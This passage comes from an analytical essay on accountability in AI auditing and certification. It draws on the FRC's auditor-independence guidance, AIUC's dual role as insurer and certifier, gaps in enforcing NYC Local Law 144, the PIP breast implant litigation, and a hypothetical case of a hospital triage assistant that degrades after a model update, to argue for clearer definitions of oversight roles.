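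*UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) describes the FRC's guidance as a warning not to overhype AI to sell extra services. The FRC accepts that AI can improve audits, and it expects auditors to share more AI insights in future. *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) notes that the risk to independence is greater when the work behind an insight is not part of the audit. Auditors do not threaten their independence by reporting matters that auditing standards require them to report, such as a weakness in the client's controls.

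The guidance concerns financial audits, but AI auditors could easily face the same problem. Suppose the triage vendor's auditor has a tool that finds age groups with too few test patients. Reporting its findings is part of the audit. But if the vendor then borrows the tool and runs it before every release, the tool becomes one of the vendor's safeguards. At the next audit, the auditor would have to judge whether its own tool works.

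The FRC's list omits capture of the requirements, probably because auditors don't normally write the rules for their clients' accounts. It belongs on a list for AI safety, where the same few organisations test models and advise on standards. Familiarity is on the FRC's list but doesn't fit neatly under the three harms, because an auditor may go easy on people it likes even when it has no advice to defend and no fee to lose.

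### The case for overlap

People who defend overlap are often right about the drawbacks of strict separation. The most serious is the loss of expertise. Boeing's engineers knew the MAX better than anyone at the FAA, and without them the government would have had to hire many more specialists or certify aircraft more slowly. Strict separation would be even harder in frontier AI, where most experts have some connection to a developer.

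Small companies cannot easily divide the work either. A triage vendor with twelve employees might have one doctor, who writes the testing policy, reviews doubtful rankings and answers the auditor's questions. Hiring a separate person for each task could cost more than the assistant earns, and the vendor might leave the market to larger competitors. Paying one firm for advice and another for an audit also costs more than buying both together.

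A body with two roles can correct mistakes quickly. An auditor who finds a weak test and knows how to fix it could save the vendor months by explaining the fix immediately. A company that writes a standard and also tests against it can fix an unclear requirement within days of finding the problem in testing.

These arguments support some overlaps much better than others. The doctor at the small vendor can safely hold several roles inside the company, provided an outsider does the audit. Speed is a weaker argument, because a body that can correct a mistake quickly may still choose not to. The representative who questioned MCAS in 2016 did so inside Boeing, which could have fixed it fastest but did not make adequate changes. Auditors can also speed up repairs without giving advice, by reporting faults as soon as they find them.

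A shortage of qualified people is the best reason to accept an overlap temporarily, but whoever accepts it should set a date to review it. Otherwise the people who hold both roles have little reason to train anyone to take over one of them.

### Matching safeguards to harms

A safeguard against one harm can be useless against another:

| Safeguard | Self-review | Financial dependence | Capture of the requirements |
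|---|---|---|---|
| A different person in the same firm does the check | Helps | Little effect | No effect |
| A waiting period after giving advice | Helps if the advice is no longer in use | No effect | No effect |
| A neutral fund pays the auditor | No effect | Helps a great deal | No effect |
| The person checking can report directly to a regulator | Helps | Helps if the law protects them | Little effect |
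| An outsider repeats a random sample of audits | Helps a great deal | Helps a great deal | No effect |
| People outside the industry vote on the requirements, or judge whether they are adequate | No effect | No effect | Helps a great deal |
| The body discloses its conflict of interest | Readers can allow for it | Readers can allow for it | Readers can allow for it |

Companies tend to offer disclosure first because it takes little effort. It helps only readers who have an alternative. A hospital that learns that its vendor's auditor also sells advice can ask for a second opinion, but a patient in the emergency department cannot. Disclosure should therefore supplement other safeguards.

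Having a second auditor repeat randomly chosen audits is the most versatile check on individual auditors, because it exposes both errors of judgment and deliberate leniency. But the second auditor would apply the same requirements as the first. If the industry had shaped the standard to suit itself, both auditors would reach the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement would make it seem correct.

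### A standard's owner that also sells insurance

In the matrix, AIUC maintains the AIUC-1 standard and does much of the auditor's work, a combination that needs safeguards. It also insures the agents it certifies. Insurance is not one of the six roles, but it gives AIUC a financial interest in both roles.

AIUC's founders argue that this interest rewards careful certification, but AIUC could still profit from certifying a vendor that a customer would consider too risky. Suppose a vendor pays $50,000 a year for its certificate and policy together, and a serious failure would cost AIUC $2 million. Ignoring other costs, AIUC makes money on average at that price as long as the yearly chance of a failure stays below 2.5%. A hospital might find a 2% chance unacceptable because of what could happen to its patients.

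Self-review would become a problem after a failure, when AIUC would have to decide whether to blame the vendor or criticise its own test or requirement. Capture by vendors is less direct because they do not write the standard, but AIUC would lose their fees and premiums if a stricter requirement drove them away.

The hardest conflict would arise over an insurance claim. Suppose the policy covers only agents that meet the standard, and the triage assistant orders the wrong blood tests after a model update that the vendor never tested. AIUC, as the insurer, would save money by deciding that the standard had required a test, even though, as the certifier, it may already have accepted the vendor's view that no test was necessary. It could read the standard strictly to avoid paying and leniently to keep its certificates attractive, and no neutral body could tell the vendor which reading was correct.

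AIUC could reduce these conflicts and still keep most of its speed. An outside panel could settle disputes over what the standard means and publish its decisions, which would bind both the certificate and the insurance policy. A separate body could accredit the auditors, and a firm with no share in the premiums could repeat some of the tests. AIUC could also publish how many certified agents had led to claims, and for what kinds of harm, so buyers could judge whether its certificates predict anything. If it would not accept an outside panel, it should give up either the insurance or the final say on what its standard means.

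## Missing roles: when a failure belongs to no one

If AIUC misread its own standard, a vendor would at least know whom to blame. It is harder to assign blame when nobody held the role that should have caught the problem. A role can be missing in four ways:

- An uncreated role is a task that no law, standard or contract gives to anyone.
- A vacant role exists on paper but has no holder. For example, a hospital's policy might name an AI safety lead whose post has been empty since March.
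- A powerless role has a holder who lacks the authority, money or knowledge to do the task, such as a night nurse who may not switch the triage assistant off.
- A split role has several holders, each of whom relies on another to do the task.

The repairs differ, because appointing someone fills a vacancy but does nothing about a task that nobody has assigned. Some cases are borderline. In the White House accord, for example, the companies promised outside auditors without defining who qualifies. One failure can also involve several kinds of missing role, as with a New York City law.

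### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021, requires independent audits of automated hiring and promotion tools for bias by sex and race. An employer must renew the audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer need not offer one unless some other law requires it. The law firm DLA Piper therefore overstates candidates' rights when it describes a right to "opt out" in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

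The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

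Under the City of New York's rules, the law covers a score, ranking or similar output only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers buy the same software and also consider an interview and work experience. The first gives the software's score 40% of the weight and the other two criteria 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each, so it doesn't, though applicants would see no difference between the two companies.

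Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone who did not help to develop or distribute the tool, does not work for the employer or vendor, and has no direct financial interest in either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules still leave auditors to settle how they get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. But an auditor becomes involved only after an employer has decided that the law applies. Nobody is responsible for checking that decision, and the law offers no formal way to challenge it.

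The early results are dated, but they show the effect. The 155 students who searched 391 employers' websites for *Null Compliance* found the 18 audits mentioned earlier and only 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. Some may have used no such tool, decided the law did not cover theirs, still been looking for an auditor, or withheld a bad result. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell a missing audit from an unnecessary one.

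Employers have a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse ratios may have chosen not to publish, so these results may not be typical of all covered employers.

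A larger search found more audits but had much the same problem. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published up to early November 2024, but found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The search took the six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register and employers put the reports in different places. Some employers or auditors posted each new report at the old one's web address, which overwrote the old report.

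Many audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race, and Gerchick and colleagues show that these gaps could hide a ratio below 0.8. For instance, if a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.84. Suppose the tool also advanced 10 of another 50 applicants, who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true rate for women would be 52 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to about 0.69.

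### Waiting for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025 its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources to fill the gap, and had not received many complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

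The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective in December 2025. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about these tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that a call handler told one test caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

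The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 had published audits, so the department had checked only employers that already accepted that the law covered them.

Sources disagree on whether the department can investigate on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* reports that the law gives it no power to do so. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells advice on these audits, report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading seems more likely, because the department defended its reliance on complaints by citing limited resources.

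Three kinds of missing role therefore overlapped. Nobody was assigned to check employers' decisions about which tools the law covered. The department had too little expertise and money to enforce the law. Responsibility for detecting violations was split, because the department relied on applicants to complain, but applicants could not know which tools the law covered unless employers told them.

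The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review audits more closely and make more use of the city's technology office. It declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more because better handling of complaints does little for applicants who don't know they have grounds for one.

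The department has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients. The warning lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. More staff could give the department the capacity it lacked, but employers will still decide for themselves whether they are covered until someone is assigned to check.

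### The PIP breast implants

Someone can also hold a role with ample powers but no duty to use them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, which EU law placed in its highest-risk class of medical devices. PIP chose the German certification company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body to assess its quality system.

Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited the implant manufacturer PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008, had them removed in 2012. PIP had become insolvent, and she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would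 have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone.

The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body had to do. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), in case C-219/15, describes a notified body's powers to arrive unannounced, carry out or request tests, and demand any information it needed to justify the certificate. But the Court held that the body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records.

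The Court rejected several parties' argument that these measures were wholly optional. A notified body must act with due diligence and stay alert. If it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take every step needed to decide whether the certificate can stand. This duty works when someone else provides the evidence, such as a complaint or a test result. In PIP's case, according to Schmitt, the evidence was in the invoices, and TÜV Rheinland had no duty to open them until it had evidence, so in effect nobody had the task of looking first.

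The Court also held that the notified body's work is meant to protect patients. But it left national law to determine when patients can claim compensation from a careless notified body, even though EU law required these bodies to carry liability insurance.

National courts disagreed. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, and the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, quashed the reversal in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The ruling favoured the French patients in the case, but it came eleven years after the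 discovery, and litigation continued.

EU lawmakers changed the task in the 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. The AI Act is closer to the old rule. A notified body must periodically audit a provider's quality management system, but it "may" carry out additional tests of the AI system during those audits. An AI provider that hides a bad result could therefore benefit from the same gap as PIP did, unless the notified body chooses to check.

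### The problem of many hands

When several people share a task, each can truthfully say that the outcome was not their doing alone. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, argued that it is difficult to hold any official morally responsible for what a modern state does, because so many people contribute in different ways. This is the "problem of many hands". Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they caused and what they could have done differently, and rejected the two usual answers, which blame whoever is at the top or everyone together.

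Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, extends the argument to companies and regulators. The common excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because it would clear everyone who could have done it and leave nobody responsible. Ignorance is also a poor excuse when a competent official should have expected that kind of mistake. For example, a triage vendor whose supplier regularly updates its model could hardly claim to be surprised by an update.

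Still, Thompson accepts that judging individuals has a limit. After an oil spill or a bank failure, everyone's separate faults may add up to much less than the damage.

The law might avoid this problem by making organisations pay. Collective liability holds a group responsible without determining each member's share of the responsibility. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its product caused even if it was not careless. Under either rule, a patient would not have to find out who at three companies should have noticed a fault. Thompson supports sanctions on organisations but objects to relying on them alone, because individuals still have to make the changes.

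Shared liability can leave a useful check undone. Suppose a yearly programme of tests costs €30,000 and would prevent €60,000 of compensation on average. If the model company, the vendor and the hospital share compensation equally, each saves only €20,000 from the tests, so none has a financial reason to pay for them alone. They could agree to share the cost, but they would then have to create the missing role by deciding who runs the tests and who acts on the results.

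Strict liability on the vendor alone would work better, since the vendor would save the full €60,000. But while liability is a useful incentive to fill a role, it is a poor replacement for one, for two reasons. A right to compensation is worth little against a company with no money, as PIP's insolvency shows. Also, nobody sues over harm they don't know about, and a patient who waited an extra hour may never learn that a software update was the cause.

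Thompson proposes naming people in advance who must monitor how an organisation works and, when they see a weakness, change it or recommend changes. If they fail, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the disaster. Such overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because knowledge tends to come from working closely with the people they watch. As Thompson admits, the remedy also increases the number of people involved, so it helps only if the new duties are more precise than the old ones.

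### Tracing a failure of the triage assistant

Suppose the assistant fails in March 2027, nine months before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to triage systems. After the model company releases an update, the assistant correctly gives high priority to only six in ten patients over 80 with serious heart trouble, down from nine in ten.

If the hospital sees one such patient a day, the assistant will rank about 17 of them too low over the next six weeks, compared with about four without the update. That is about one mistake every five twelve-hour shifts. Nurses correct some of these rankings, and each correction looks like an isolated case.

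The vendor has a sensible policy requiring accuracy tests for each age group before a new version of its assistant goes live. Its staff take "new version" to mean only the vendor's own releases, so nobody runs the tests.

| Role | Duty to notice? | Information? | Power to stop it? | Forum to answer to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard maintainer | No; it writes requirements for many organisations | None about this assistant | No | Its members |
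| Implementer: model company | Not for triage | Knew about the update, but not its effect on rankings | Yes, by restoring the old model | Regulators of general-purpose models; the vendor under its contract |
| Implementer: vendor | Only for its own releases | Had the test cases but did not run them | Yes, at every hospital | Its certification body and customers |
| Implementer: hospital | Only in general terms | Had records of delays, but nobody sorted them by age | Yes, at this hospital | Health regulators and courts |
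| Policy owner: vendor's clinical safety director | Must enforce the policy as written | Nobody reported the update | Yes | The vendor's board |
| Auditor | Only at the next audit | Will see complete records of the vendor's own releases | Can suspend the certificate, but cannot stop the assistant | Its accreditation body |
| Human reviewer: nurse | For each patient | One case at a time | Can move a patient, but cannot switch the assistant off | The hospital |
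| Affected-party advocate | No legal duty | None until a family complains | No; it can only complain | The people it speaks for |

Everyone in the table answers to some forum, but no one had the duty, the information and the power together. The model company left testing for triage to the companies that use its model, the vendor trusted its supplier's own tests, and the hospital relied on its own nurses and the vendor's certificate. The auditor could arrive in the summer, find a test result for every release and report that the policy was working.

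From December 2027 the Act will require the vendor to monitor the assistant and correct faults, and the hospital to watch how it performs. That will narrow the gap, but someone will still have to decide whether a supplier's update requires a new test.

The vendor is better placed than the hospital to take on the task, because it can test once for every hospital that uses the assistant. It already has the test cases and the power to act, so only its duty would need to be widened. A hospital has its patients' records, but if forty hospitals use the assistant, each would have to run the same tests, and a small one would see too few older patients to be sure of its results.

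### Rewriting one role

The clinical safety director's job description currently reads: "Ensures that no new version of the assistant goes live without accuracy tests for each age group." The vendor could replace it with this:

"The person in this role ensures that the assistant passes accuracy tests for each age group within twelve hours of any change that could alter its rankings, whoever makes the change. If the assistant fails, or no result arrives in time, the director or the deputy on call restores the last version that passed or switches the assistant off."

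The vendor runs the same test cases every night so that it doesn't have to rely on the model company to tell it about updates. A hundred patients over 80 would be enough to reveal a fall from 90% to 60%, though a smaller fall would need more. After the Tuesday update, the test fails overnight and the deputy restores the previous model on Wednesday morning. On average, the update causes the assistant to rank fewer than one seriously ill older patient too low.

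The new duty has drawbacks. The vendor can restore an old model only if the model company still offers it, so the contract must guarantee its availability for a period. A false alarm would send forty hospitals back to ordinary triage for a morning, and their nurses must be ready for that. The director also takes on more blame, which is fair only if the vendor provides the staff and testing budget the duty requires. Without them, the director would hold a role that used to be split but lack the power to carry it out.

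### What a role definition needs

The new wording defines what the director must do, which changes count and who steps in at night, but not yet who can question the director or what records the director must keep. A complete definition has nine fields, each addressing a failure in one of these cases.

| Field | What can go wrong without it | Entry for the clinical safety director |
|---|---|---|
| Task | TÜV Rheinland could read PIP's invoices but had no general duty to | Have the assistant tested and act on the result |
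| Object | The vendor's policy missed the model company's update | Any change that could alter rankings, whoever makes it |
| Powers | New York's department lacked expertise and money | Restore an old version or switch the assistant off, without the product director's consent; control a testing budget |
| Evidence owed | New bias audits replaced old ones at the same web address | Dated results of every test, including failures, kept for five years |
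| Incompatibilities | New York employers judge their own coverage | May not run sales or product development, or earn a bonus for meeting release dates |
| Escalation | A call handler sent a test caller back to the employer | Tell hospitals about a failed test the same day and the board within a week |
| Forum | Nobody could formally challenge an employer's decision on coverage | The board, which must question the director every quarter and hear from hospitals |
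| Sanction | A New York employer may lose more by publishing a bad audit than by publishing none | The board can remove the director for missed tests or hidden results, but not for a false alarm |
| Substitute | An update arrives at night, or the post is vacant | A trained deputy with the same powers |

Some of these entries conflict. The engineer who built the assistant may know it best, but the incompatibilities would exclude that engineer from the job. The vendor could let the engineer design the tests and have the director set the pass mark and decide what to do after a failure. If a small vendor has nobody else, an outside doctor could serve as the substitute and approve every exception.

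The evidence field should also define what a missing record means. Under the new definition, a missing test result counts as a failure, so the director or deputy must restore the last version that passed or switch the assistant off. Local Law 144 has the opposite effect, because when an employer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it had anything to publish.

New York could correct that without auditing every employer. It could require any employer that uses software to score or rank candidates to sign and file a short declaration of whether the law covers the tool and, if not, why. The department would have to check a random sample and publish the declarations in one register, and it would have the power to see how an employer weighs the score. Employers would object to the paperwork, and some would file false declarations. But applicants could look up an employer and challenge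 its declaration, and the department could investigate employers that had filed nothing.
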